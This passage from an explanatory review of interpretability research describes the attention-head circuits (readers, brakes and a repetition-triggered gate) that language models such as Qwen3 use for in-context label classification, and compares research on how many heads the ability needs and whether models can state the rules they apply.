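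A reader head selects a label by class, but it outputs a copy of a token from the prompt. The circuit therefore fits both accounts of in-context learning, since it matches a latent concept to find the answer and then copies it. It is close to the weighted vote that Han and colleagues proposed, and neither can output a capital that isn't in the prompt.

### A formula for the readers' attention

Gao and Gao call the residual stream at a label token a slot. Because a reader's attention weights must sum to one, the matching slots compete for attention with the other slots and the rest of the prompt. The strongest competitor is usually the first token, at position zero, which many heads attend to when nothing else matches well. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

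Suppose that $n$ of $N$ slots match the query. Let every matching slot have an attention score of $L$ and every other slot a score of 0, and let $B$ be the sum of the exponentials of the scores at all other positions, including the sink. The share of attention on matching slots is then

$$m = \frac{n\,e^L}{n\,e^L + (N-n) + B}.$$

For example, if 6 of 12 slots match and $L = 2$, the matching slots contribute $6e^2 \approx 44.3$ and the others contribute 6. The result depends heavily on $B$.

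| Sink and remaining positions ($B$) | Matching slots | Other slots | Sink and remaining positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

In both cases, the head gives 7.39 times as much weight to each matching slot as to each non-matching one. But when $B$ is 200, it copies much less from both kinds of slot.

The formula follows from the softmax function, but only experiments can show whether each head has fixed values of $L$ and $B$ that describe its attention in different prompts. Gao and Gao fitted these values on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two, three, four or six classes, so that six, four, three or two slots matched. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama.

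A tolerance of 0.1 is loose for the many heads that place only a few hundredths of their attention on matching slots, so the heads that place 0.6 to 0.8 there are a better test. The researchers also used the fitted values to predict attention in prompts with only one slot per class, which they had left out of the fitting. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama, so the formula transferred reasonably well to these prompts.

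The formula failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had required a median error below 0.07, but the errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. For more than 90% of heads, the formula predicted too much attention to matching slots. In the illustrative case with $B = 20$, it predicts that the share rises from 0.63 to 0.70 when 9 of 18 slots match. The share changed much less in real heads. One reader in Qwen placed 0.18 of its attention on six matching slots and 0.19 on nine.

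Each head seems to give one nearly fixed total of attention to the matching slots and another to the sink, so additional matches share the same total. Gao and Gao can't explain why. The formula is therefore useful for prompts of a given length, but it doesn't describe how the heads respond to more demonstrations.

### How repeated labels open the read

Copying a label after every arrow would often be a mistake, since arrows also occur in texts that contain no demonstrations. Gao and Gao found that the models copy labels more readily when at least one label has already appeared twice. With one demonstration per class, the model gave the right label about 20% of the time. This rose to 60–80% with two per class and 96% with six.

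To isolate the effect of repetition, they compared prompts of the same length that differed only in their later labels. In one prompt, sentences about food have the label "foo" and enthusiastic reviews have the label "bar", and each label appears twice. In the other, the second pair of labels is "vex" and "baz", so no label repeats.

At the final arrow in Qwen, a single direction in the residual stream, which Gao and Gao call the gate, perfectly distinguished new prompts with repeated labels (a value of about +18) from those without (about −21). Part of this signal comes from sixteen heads in layers 1–9 that attend from a label token to earlier copies of the same token. Ablating them reduced the value on prompts with repeated labels from +18.3 to −0.3, about halfway to −21. Ablating sixteen random heads changed it by less than 1. Gao and Gao don't know where the other half of the signal comes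 from.

These early heads match tokens by identity, as the first part of some induction circuits does. The readers select a label by its class, but the signal that triggers them depends on exact repetition of tokens.

The signal works mainly by moving attention off position zero. When the researchers added it to prompts without repeated labels, in three of the strongest readers the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to matching slots. In the illustrative case, reducing $B$ from 200 to 20 corresponds to a fall of 2.3 nats if the sink accounts for all of $B$. The signal also increased the difference between matching and non-matching slots, but only by 0.34 to 0.48 nats.

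Moving attention to the labels accounts for only part of the gate's effect on the answer. After ablating the sixteen early heads, Gao and Gao added the gate signal to prompts without repeats, which raised Qwen's margin by 0.58 nats. When they removed the signal only from the queries of twenty readers, the gain fell to 0.43 nats. Removing a random direction instead left the gain unchanged. About a quarter of the effect therefore passed through those readers' queries, and about a third did when the signal was doubled. They could not fully trace the rest.

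The gate also differs between models. On prompts without repeats, Qwen produced a label 10% of the time and Llama 67%. In Llama, the heads with the highest induction scores hold attention on the sink, and ablating them raised the margin by about a nat. In SmolLM3, ablating the heads that detect repeats raised the margin by 0.90 nats instead of lowering it, possibly because these heads also carry other information. The evidence for the whole chain, from repeated labels to the answer, is good only in Qwen.

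Gao and Gao found a gate in four sizes of Qwen3 as well. Adding each model's own signal to prompts without repeats raised the margin by 1.75 nats at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.95 at 1.7 billion, 0.25 at 4 billion and 1.11 at 8 billion. In the 4-billion-parameter model, where they had first described the gate, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero until they doubled the signal.

### Brake heads and the order of the demonstrations

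The readers attend more to recent labels. In Qwen, their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, which gives the last label between 1.6 and 2.3 times as much attention as an equally good match at the start. Yu and Ananiadou had attributed a similar bias to the way models encode position. When they removed the direct effect of position from their twelve heads, the standard deviation of accuracy across demonstration orders fell by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. Much of the variation remained, and they suggested that position also affects what earlier layers extract.

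Gao and Gao found 24 heads in Qwen that counter this bias by lowering the probability of the most recent label. They call these heads brakes. Ablating all 24 raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. In Llama, the increases were 1.90 and 0.12 nats. In SmolLM3, three heads account for most of the effect of order.

Without the brakes, Qwen tended to favor whichever label came last, so its larger average margin was not necessarily an improvement. The brakes correct for order only on average. In the intact model, rearranging twelve demonstrations left the mean margin the same but changed the margin on half of the individual prompts by more than a nat.

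It isn't clear how the brakes arise in training. Gao and Gao expected that fine-tuning Qwen on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen the brakes, because a preference for recent labels does more harm in those prompts. But after 400 steps, ablating the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after the same amount of fine-tuning on prompts with few demonstrations. The readers became about three times as important in both cases.

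The position of a single misleading example can also matter. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models demonstrations of an unstated arithmetic operation and changed the operation in one of them. Accuracy fell by as much as 58 percentage points, depending partly on which demonstration they changed. In 81% of the cases where the change made Qwen3-4B answer wrongly, the model had used the operation from the altered example. If models weighted every demonstration equally, one wrong example among eight should rarely decide the answer.

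Jiao and colleagues found early heads that attend too much to certain positions and late heads that then favour the wrong operation. Ablating a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. They aren't necessarily related to the brakes, since this task requires the model to calculate a number instead of copying a label.

### Labels with meanings of their own

Arbitrary labels force a model to learn from the demonstrations. If the labels are words such as "animal" and "food", the model can also use what it knows about the words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) made these two sources conflict by reversing all the labels in the demonstrations. They scored the answers by the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell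 from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models mostly kept answering according to the meaning of the words.

To see how their circuit handles this conflict, Gao and Gao used four familiar distinctions: animals and food, English and Spanish, questions and statements, and implied good and bad outcomes. They labelled each prompt in four ways, with arbitrary symbols, rare words, meaningful words, and the same meaningful words swapped. With arbitrary labels, the heads they had already identified preserved much more of the margin than random sets of heads did in all three models. This is better evidence of concept matching than the results with invented words.

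For meaningful labels, they divided the margin into a part that follows the demonstrations, $R$, and a part that follows the meaning of the words, $P$. If the two parts add up, they support the same answer when the labels are natural and opposite answers when the labels are exchanged:

$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P.$$

The correct answer in both cases is the one the demonstrations imply. In Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so $R$ is half their sum, 2.87, and $P$ is half their difference, 2.52. The two parts were also of similar size in SmolLM3 and Llama. The calculation assumes that swapping the labels only reverses the effect of meaning, which may not be quite true if an unusual label reduces the demonstrations' influence on the model.

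Gao and Gao argue that the meaning part comes mostly from outside their circuit. As one piece of evidence, they report that removing all the MLPs at the end of the prompt except certain late ones lowered the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with arbitrary symbols. But the margin with natural labels started about three times as large, so the proportional loss was similar. This comparison alone doesn't show that the MLPs are especially important for word meaning.

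*Task Schema and Binding* (2025) offers some separate support for such a division. Patching late MLP activations from prompts pairing names with foods into prompts pairing names with sports shifted the model's predictions towards foods in every trial. Transferring a particular pairing, such as Tim with basketball, worked in only 62% of cases, and less often when the model already favoured another answer.

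The same calculation for four sizes of Qwen3 shows how the balance changes. All figures are in nats.

| Parameters | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | Demonstrations ($R$) | Word meaning ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both parts grow with model size, but the part that follows the demonstrations grows faster. All four models have readers, brakes and a gate, so larger models don't seem to need a new mechanism to follow exchanged labels. Gao and Gao also added up the effects of the brakes, the heads that hold down the influence of word meaning, and the total rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. This fits the idea that brakes help larger models follow the demonstrations, but with only four models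 from one family, many other quantities that grow with size would fit equally well.

Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes models better at learning arbitrary labels but less likely to go against the meaning of words. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, $R$ was 7.30 nats and $P$ was 6.75, both about two and a half times their values in the base model, so their ratio hardly changed.

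### How the parts develop in training

Gao and Gao looked for the same behaviour in training checkpoints of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models. They tested three abilities: copying a repeated label, not copying when no label had repeated, and preferring the label of the right class.

| Ability | 1-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | present at first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | present at first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
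| Holding back without repeats | appears between 315 and 839 billion tokens | present at first checkpoint |
| Preferring the right class | never appears | appears by 630 billion tokens |

They conclude that the abilities emerge in this order, but neither model shows the whole sequence. The larger one could already copy and hold back when they first tested it, and the smaller one never learned to match classes. Each result also rests on only thirty prompts of each kind. Copying repeated labels fairly clearly comes well before matching by class, at least in the larger model, but the gate's place in the sequence is less certain.

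They also built the circuit by hand, setting the weights of a three-layer transformer without MLPs so that writers, a repeat detector, a gate and readers did the jobs described above. The model chose the right labels, and disabling the repeat detector sent the readers' attention back to the sink. This shows that the parts are sufficient for the behaviour, but not that training would produce them.

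The experiment used transformers with four layers and 3.4 million parameters, trained on an artificial version of the task. Each of 48 words belonged to two of eight hidden classes, and a "sentence" was three words with exactly one class in common. The labels' meanings changed from prompt to prompt, so the models could not memorise them. The models learned the task abruptly, after 8,000 to 30,000 steps. They stored the classes at the label tokens, and one or two heads in the last layer read the classes from there.

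But these models had no gate. Their margins were about the same whether or not labels repeated, and the direction that should have separated the two kinds of prompt did so barely better than chance. The demonstrations in their training data always gave the right label for the query, so training never required a gate.

Gao and Gao then changed the training data so that copying a label was always wrong when no label had repeated. Four of the five models trained this way learned the task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and 2 without. In two models, pushing the gate signal towards "no repeats" reduced the margin on prompts with repeated labels from about 9 nats to about 1, while a random push of the same size left it at 6 or 7. In two models, the opposite push raised the margin on prompts without repeats, from 2.3 nats to 8.0 in one and from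 2.0 to 4.0 in the other.

This is good evidence that a transformer can develop a gate when training penalises copying unrepeated labels. It is less clear whether pretrained models have one for the same reason, because ordinary text doesn't penalise such copying so consistently. Gao and Gao only conjecture that labels without repeats are too weak a sign of a reliable pattern to override what the model would otherwise predict.

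## How many heads the capacity needs

About ninety reader heads in Qwen3-4B help choose between "foo" and "bar", yet removing any one of them hardly changes the answer. The readers could be redundant, with others taking over when one is removed, or each could supply a small part of the answer. Gao and Gao assessed their circuit with three tests from Wang and colleagues, who traced a circuit in GPT-2 in 2022. A circuit is faithful if it produces the behaviour on its own, complete if it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour, and minimal if every part is necessary.

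### Redundant heads and heads that add up

These tests can give different results for the same heads. Suppose two heads, A and B, together supply a margin of 2 nats. The table shows the margin left after each ablation.

| How the heads work | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each head supplies half | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither head works without the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

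If removing two heads together raises the loss by 2 nats, the separate increases from removing each head alone add up to 0 nats when either head is enough, 2 when each supplies half, and 4 when neither works alone. Testing heads one at a time therefore gives the right total only if their contributions are additive.

If either of two heads, A and B, is enough for the task, then A alone is a faithful circuit, but it isn't complete, because the model still works without it. The pair is complete, but neither head is necessary in the intact model. Wang and colleagues' minimality test handles this by counting A as necessary if removing it affects performance once B is gone. Gao and Gao found that no single reader or brake (a head that lowers the probability of the most recent label) was necessary in the intact model. They did not run the conditional test, so this result doesn't show that their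 circuit contains superfluous heads.

The effects of real heads don't simply add up either. Gao and Gao examined the heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen that were not yet part of their circuit, using prompts with rare words as labels. The effects of removing these heads one at a time added up to a loss of only 0.01 nats, but removing them all together caused a loss of 0.36 nats. Removing some of the heads alone raised the margin, but removing them after the others were gone did not.

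In Qwen, the largest drop in the margin from removing any single head was 0.14 nats, for one of the two heads that carry the query's class. Removing a single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats, while removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. The contrast is clearer in Llama. When Gao and Gao removed 288 of its heads one at a time, 271 of the removals changed the margin by at most 0.03 nats, and none changed it by more than 0.12. Yet removing the twenty highest-ranked readers together on new prompts lowered the margin by 0.56 nats, while removing twenty random heads had no effect. With six demonstrations instead of twelve, the effect of removing the twenty readers was too small to detect.

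### The limit on what one head can write

Gao and Gao argue that the model needs many heads because each can add only a little to the answer. They derive an upper limit on the direct contribution of head $i$ to the margin:

$$\text{contribution}_i \le \frac{m_i\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(i)}\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the share of the head's attention on the relevant label tokens, $\Delta v$ is the difference between what is stored at those tokens for the two labels, and $W_{OV}^{(i)}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The vector $w$ is the direction in the residual stream that favours the correct label over the other, and the final normalisation divides the stream by $\rho$. If a head would contribute 0.4 nats with all its attention on the relevant tokens, it can contribute at most 0.2 nats with half its attention there.

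No head in Qwen wrote more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so the margin of 0.68 nats on these prompts needs at least four heads. Switching the query's class changed the margin by 1.3 nats. Four heads could also produce that change, as Gao and Gao point out, because a head can go from adding 0.2 nats to subtracting 0.2. They nevertheless use a minimum of seven heads to explain why the circuit has so many readers, but that minimum would apply only if the margin itself were 1.3 nats.

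The measured contributions are spread across many more heads than this minimum. In Qwen, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change and 46 for 80%. In SmolLM3, eight heads accounted for half and 45 for 80%.

The limit applies only to what heads write directly into the final scores, so it doesn't establish Gao and Gao's conclusion that no single head could be responsible for the answer. An earlier head can write almost nothing there and still determine the answer by changing what later heads do. The two heads that carry the query's class work this way. Attention heads in the last six layers write 0.66 of the 0.68 nats, while heads in layers 21–29, which include the readers, write only 0.14, and the late MLPs subtract 0.11. Ranking heads by direct contribution therefore favours those near the end of the chain.

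Counting heads also leaves out the MLPs, which pass on part of what the readers collect. With rare words as labels, late attention heads relayed about a quarter of the readers' effect in Qwen, late MLPs relayed about two fifths, and the rest reached the final scores directly. The proportions were similar in SmolLM3, but in Llama the readers' effect did not seem to depend on a late relay.

Two further experiments tested the explanation. If direct contributions add up, removing the seven heads that contribute most in the last layers should lower Qwen's margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The margin fell by 0.16 nats, with an interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24, so the result provides little support for the prediction.

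The other experiment gave clearer evidence that heads lack more than output strength. If strength were all they lacked, a few readers with stronger outputs could replace the rest. Gao and Gao doubled the outputs of three readers, which raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare words and 0.25 with arbitrary symbols, compared with at most 0.04 for three random heads. They then removed the other seventeen readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats with rare words. Multiplying the three remaining outputs by four reduced this loss only to 0.46, and multiplying them by eight made it worse. The other readers must therefore supply information that these three lack. Gao and Gao say they don't know why training spreads the work among the readers in this way.

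### Concentrated and distributed steps

Some steps of the circuit depend on far fewer components than others do. The table shows the share of each patching effect that the leading components account for in Qwen.

| Step | Components | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the query's class | 2 heads | 40% |
| Supplying the label's identity | 3 of 72 key-value groups | about half |
| Storing a sentence's class at its label | about 20 heads | 64–92% |
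| Reading labels of the matching class | 20 of about 90 readers | 60% |

No head that stores a sentence's class accounts for more than 5% of the effect. Removing six of these heads does no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

The three key-value groups are less concentrated than three individual heads would be. Qwen has 32 heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set and the three groups serve twelve heads. One group alone accounts for a quarter of the effect, but any or all of its four heads might be using it.

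Qwen carries the query's class in two heads, but SmolLM3 and Llama spread it over more, so a small number of heads in one model doesn't show that a task needs only a few. Even Qwen needs other heads to store classes and read labels.

### Keeping only the circuit

Testing whether a set of heads is sufficient requires keeping that set and removing the others. Gao and Gao did this at the final arrow of the prompt. They first kept 67 heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head with a reference value. All heads still worked normally at earlier positions, so the experiment tests how many heads the model needs in order to use the classes at the label tokens, but not how many it needs to put them there.

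Whether the test worked depended on the reference value. When Gao and Gao used each head's average output on ordinary text, keeping the 67 heads was no better than keeping 67 random heads or none. These averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' normal outputs as averages over the experiment's own prompts were. Using them for a thousand heads at once pushed the residual stream far from any input the later layers had received.

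They then took the reference values from other prompts with the same pair of labels and added twelve heads found by testing the remaining heads one at a time. Later they added another 110 heads, found using prompts with meaningful words as labels. The table shows the margins in nats when each reference value came from a single matching prompt.

| Heads kept at the final arrow | Arbitrary symbols | Rare words |
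|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 from the circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| About 79 random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 from the circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 random heads | −0.09 | 0.16 |

With 79 heads, or 7% of the total, the model keeps about half its margin for arbitrary symbols and three fifths for rare words. When the reference is instead an average over matching prompts, these shares rise to three fifths and three quarters. These heads do much better than random heads, but they aren't the whole mechanism.

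Much of the missing contribution comes from the first twenty layers. Replacing the remaining heads there lowered the margin by 0.16 nats with arbitrary symbols and 0.29 with rare words. But when Gao and Gao removed each of the 640 heads in these layers individually, 636 of the removals changed the margin by no more than 0.02 nats. This part of the contribution seems to be spread thinly over hundreds of heads.

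With 189 heads (16% of the total), the margin is more than twice its normal size. Gao and Gao treat this as evidence that the circuit is complete in the layers that carry out the mechanism. It is good evidence that these heads can choose the right label from the stored classes. But a circuit that fully explained the margin would reproduce its normal size, and this one leaves out many late heads that normally reduce the margin.

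Such results can be sensitive to the choice of reference. In the same experiment, Gao and Gao first mistakenly took the reference from the next prompt in their dataset, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels. With arbitrary symbols, keeping 79 heads then seemed to raise the margin by 0.49 nats. After they matched the labels, keeping those heads lowered it by 0.28. This 0.77-nat difference is larger than the margin they were trying to explain.

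Meaningful labels also increase the number of heads involved. On prompts with labels such as "animal" and "food", the circuit that Gao and Gao had found with arbitrary labels preserved only about a quarter of the demonstrations' influence on the answer in Qwen, and a little under half in SmolLM3 and Llama. They then tested the other heads one at a time. They expected at most ten more to matter in Qwen's last eight layers, but found 37. The complete search found the 110 additional heads in the table, most of which barely matter when the label is an arbitrary symbol. Many more heads seem able to copy a familiar word than an arbitrary one.

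With all 189 heads in its set, Qwen lost so little of the demonstrations' influence that the loss could not be distinguished from zero. Llama kept 86% of this influence with 163 of its 672 heads, and SmolLM3 kept 81% with 122 of its 576. Even for a choice between two labels, these sets contain between 16% and 24% of a model's heads.

### Model size and instruction tuning

Gao and Gao repeated the search in four sizes of Qwen3. They removed heads one at a time from roughly the upper two thirds of the layers. They counted a head as a reader if removing it lowered the margin by a statistically significant amount, or as a brake if removing it raised the margin.

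| Parameters | Heads tested | Readers | Readers as share of heads tested | Largest reader's share of the margin | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 288 | 70 | 24% | 22% | 13 |
| 1.7 billion | 288 | 48 | 17% | 18% | 13 |
| 4 billion | 640 | 89 | 14% | 18% | 56 |
| 8 billion | 640 | 103 | 16% | 15% | 32 |

Gao and Gao conclude that larger models spread the reading over more heads. The largest model has the most readers, and its strongest reader accounts for a smaller part of the margin than in the other models. But the two larger models also have more heads in total, and a smaller share of those heads are readers than in the smallest model. The results are therefore good evidence that larger models don't concentrate this task in a handful of heads, but weak evidence that they spread it over a larger fraction of the network.

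The counts also depend on statistical precision, because a test with more prompts can detect smaller effects. Summing the effects weights each head by the size of its effect, though the sums also include only significant effects. For reader heads, the sum rose from 2.1 nats in the smallest model to 5.9 in the largest. For brake heads, it rose from 0.8 to 3.8 nats at 4 billion parameters, then fell to 3.3 at 8 billion, whereas Gao and Gao had predicted a steady rise. These sums add up the effects of separate ablations, so they don't show what would happen if all the heads were removed together.

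Some heads have the same role at the same position in different models. The two larger models have their five strongest readers and five strongest brakes in the same places. The two smaller ones share their two strongest brakes and nine readers. Gao and Gao can't tell whether this is due to the starting weights, the order of the training data or the task itself.

The same set of heads also works after instruction tuning. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao kept the 189 heads they had identified in the base model, without searching again. With arbitrary or rare labels, the average margin was at least as high as in the intact model. Removing the 189 heads at the final arrow lowered the margin by 0.61 nats with arbitrary symbols and 1.00 with rare words, almost exactly as much as removing every head there.

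With meaningful labels, the 189 heads preserved 79% of the demonstrations' influence, while a random set preserved none. The unnamed heads in layers 16–27 also suppressed the influence of word meaning more strongly than before instruction tuning. Tuning seems to have changed the heads' strength more than their roles, at least in this model.

### Predicting a label and stating the rule

These counts depend on what the model has to do. In Gao and Gao's experiments, it only has to prefer the correct label, which it might do without working out a complete rule. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) compared models' ability to apply a hidden rule with their ability to state it.

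The components in their component-level study are parts of a rule, not parts of a model. They removed no heads, layers or MLPs, so their results can't show whether a small or large set of these carries either ability. The results matter here because heads found by measuring correct predictions may not carry the whole concept behind the demonstrations.

Each input in Liu and colleagues' main experiments had seven or eight attributes, and each attribute was low, medium or high. A rule placed conditions on up to four attributes. For example, an item might "help" if its first attribute is at least medium and its fifth is at most medium, and otherwise "hurt". Some rules required all the conditions, some required any one of them, and some required two out of three or three out of four. The researchers told the models which of these three forms to use.

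The researchers generated 48 rules and gave the models either 100 or 200 demonstrations of each. They checked every rule their generator could produce and confirmed that each set of demonstrations was compatible with only one, except for one set of 100 that was compatible with two. Missing evidence therefore cannot explain most of the models' errors, provided that the models were choosing from the same range of rules.

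Liu and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. In one test, a model predicted whether a new item would help or hurt. In the other, it listed the relevant attributes and their allowed levels, and the researchers applied this rule to the same items. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Form of the rule | Accuracy of direct predictions | Accuracy of the stated rule |
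|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 72–83% | 52–63% |
| Any condition | 69–80% | 50–51% |
| A minimum number of conditions | 67–73% | 51–53% |

Depending on the model, the stated rule gave the wrong answer for 32–39% of the items that the model had classified correctly. No model listed exactly the right attributes. They listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes on average, almost all of those in the input, and often allowed too many levels.

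Requiring a rule to list exactly the right attributes is stricter than requiring it to classify every possible input correctly. If a rule requires all its conditions to hold, adding an irrelevant attribute with all three levels allowed doesn't change how it classifies any input. This may explain why 6% of the rules of this form from Qwen2.5-72B classified every possible input correctly even though none listed exactly the right attributes. For every other combination of model and rule form, the share that classified every input correctly was zero.

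Difficulty in following a rule explains at most part of the gap. When Liu and colleagues gave the models the correct rule, in the format the models had used to state their own, accuracy ranged from 64% to 99%. Some models had trouble even with a correct rule, but most scored much higher with it than their own stated rules did.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models parts of the rule as hints. Naming the relevant attributes helped when all conditions had to hold, where the share of fully correct rules was between 19% and 84%, but it did not help with the other two forms. Supplying both the attributes and their allowed levels raised the share to between 81% and 100% for rules that required all conditions or any one of them. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models need complementary pieces of information, but for these two forms the attributes and levels are the complete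 rule, so the models only had to restate what was in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues also ran a more informative test with wrong hints, adding one incorrect level to each attribute. The share of correct rules fell in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and form, and was already zero in the twelfth. For rules that require any one of several conditions, the best result fell from 100% to 38%. The models seem to have relied on the hint instead of correcting it from the demonstrations. Two of the success rates with correct hints, for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, differ between the paper's tables, but the decline is too large for this discrepancy to matter.

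Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 rules that required a minimum number of conditions. When they trained it only to state rules, it got 96% of new rules fully right, but its accuracy at predicting labels fell from 64% to 50%, which is chance. This may be partly because the model had forgotten how to answer with a single label. Training on both tasks raised the two scores to 97% and 98%, and the scores were at least 94% on the forms of rule that were absent from training.

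The study's main limitation is that a model may use information it can't put into words. The prompt also required a strict format and as few changes as possible to an initially empty rule, which could make the rule harder to state. But asking the models to reason step by step or revise their answers didn't consistently help. Correct predictions also don't show that the model has the whole rule internally, since it could do fairly well by comparing a new item with similar demonstrations. Liu and colleagues leave the connection with the model's internal computations to future work.

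### Computations that span several heads

The number of heads may also depend on treating each head as a separate part. Designers divide an attention layer into heads, but training could spread one operation across several heads or put several operations into one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a different division for the weights of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

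They approximated each weight matrix by a sum of simple matrices, which they call parameter subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

In the matrix that produces attention queries, the vector $V_c$ determines what a subcomponent reads from the residual stream, and $U_c$ determines what it adds to the queries of each head in the layer. A subcomponent can therefore act in one head or several. The method looks for subcomponents of which the model needs only a few on any given input, so that removing any combination of the rest barely changes the model's output. To make this condition stricter, Bushnaq and colleagues also chose combinations during training that were likely to disrupt the output.

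In the layer they studied most closely, every query and key subcomponent was spread across multiple heads, and most had some weight in every head. They call this suggestive but only indirect evidence that heads share computations, because a weight can be present without having much effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the idea on attention to the previous token, which provides the first step of the usual induction circuit. The clearest previous-token head in this layer placed about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, and other heads also placed considerable attention there. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together seemed to produce this pattern in several heads. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing other query subcomponents had no visible effect on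 average attention.

They consider this strong evidence that the behaviour is distributed across heads. It shows that several heads depend on the same direction in the residual stream. But the method doesn't penalize a subcomponent for spanning heads, so one subcomponent may combine operations that are similar but work independently. The heads also seem to read largely different information from earlier positions, although the evidence for this is weak. The heads could therefore use the same rule to choose which positions to attend to and still contribute separately to the model's output.

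If the previous-token operation works this way in larger models, ablating the single best previous-token head would remove only part of the operation, along with whatever the head does with the other 40% of its attention. But Bushnaq and colleagues did not study in-context learning, so their results don't show how many heads the tasks in this debate need.

*Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions? (2026)* gives related evidence from a classification task with images in the prompt. It reports that 14.77% of all heads attended most to demonstrations of the query's class at least 80% of the time. After the researchers removed one low-dimensional structure from the model's activations, only 1.42% did. Many heads therefore seem to use the same representation of the classes, so the ability would look widely distributed if we counted heads but compact if we counted the dimensions they read.

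### Why the estimates differ

The head counts differ partly because the tasks need different operations and each experiment isolates a different part of its task, so the counts don't contradict each other. The pair of heads that carries an unnamed country in Gemma-2-27B supplies one intermediate result, whereas the 189 heads in Qwen include those that find labels, copy them and suppress competing answers. Copying word meanings in Llama-2-7b worked best with about 80 heads.

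More formal tasks may depend on fewer heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit (2026)* studies patterns such as ABA and ABB and divides the computation into three stages. Some heads remained among the top five for their stage whether the prompt contained one, two, four or ten demonstrations. This is evidence for a stable core, but a top-five ranking doesn't show how many other heads contribute. On a related task with sequences of letters, a single head dominated each of two stages in Gemma 2-2B.

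The cut-off has a similar effect when researchers choose heads by their share of the total. In Qwen, 14 heads account for half of the total direct contribution, and 46 account for 80%. Yin and Steinhardt also chose their 2% cut-off for FV heads rather than measuring it. A graph of performance at many cut-offs is more informative than any one of these figures.

Researchers can remove heads differently depending on what they are measuring. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes ablating 1–20% of heads, ranked by induction score or FV score, in models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters. To measure few-shot performance, the researchers replace each ablated head's output with its average at the last token of prompts from 29 tasks. To measure loss on ordinary text, they replace the output at every position with its average over ordinary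 text. Each method suits its measure, but when a head seems more important for one measure than the other, part of the difference may come from the replacement method.
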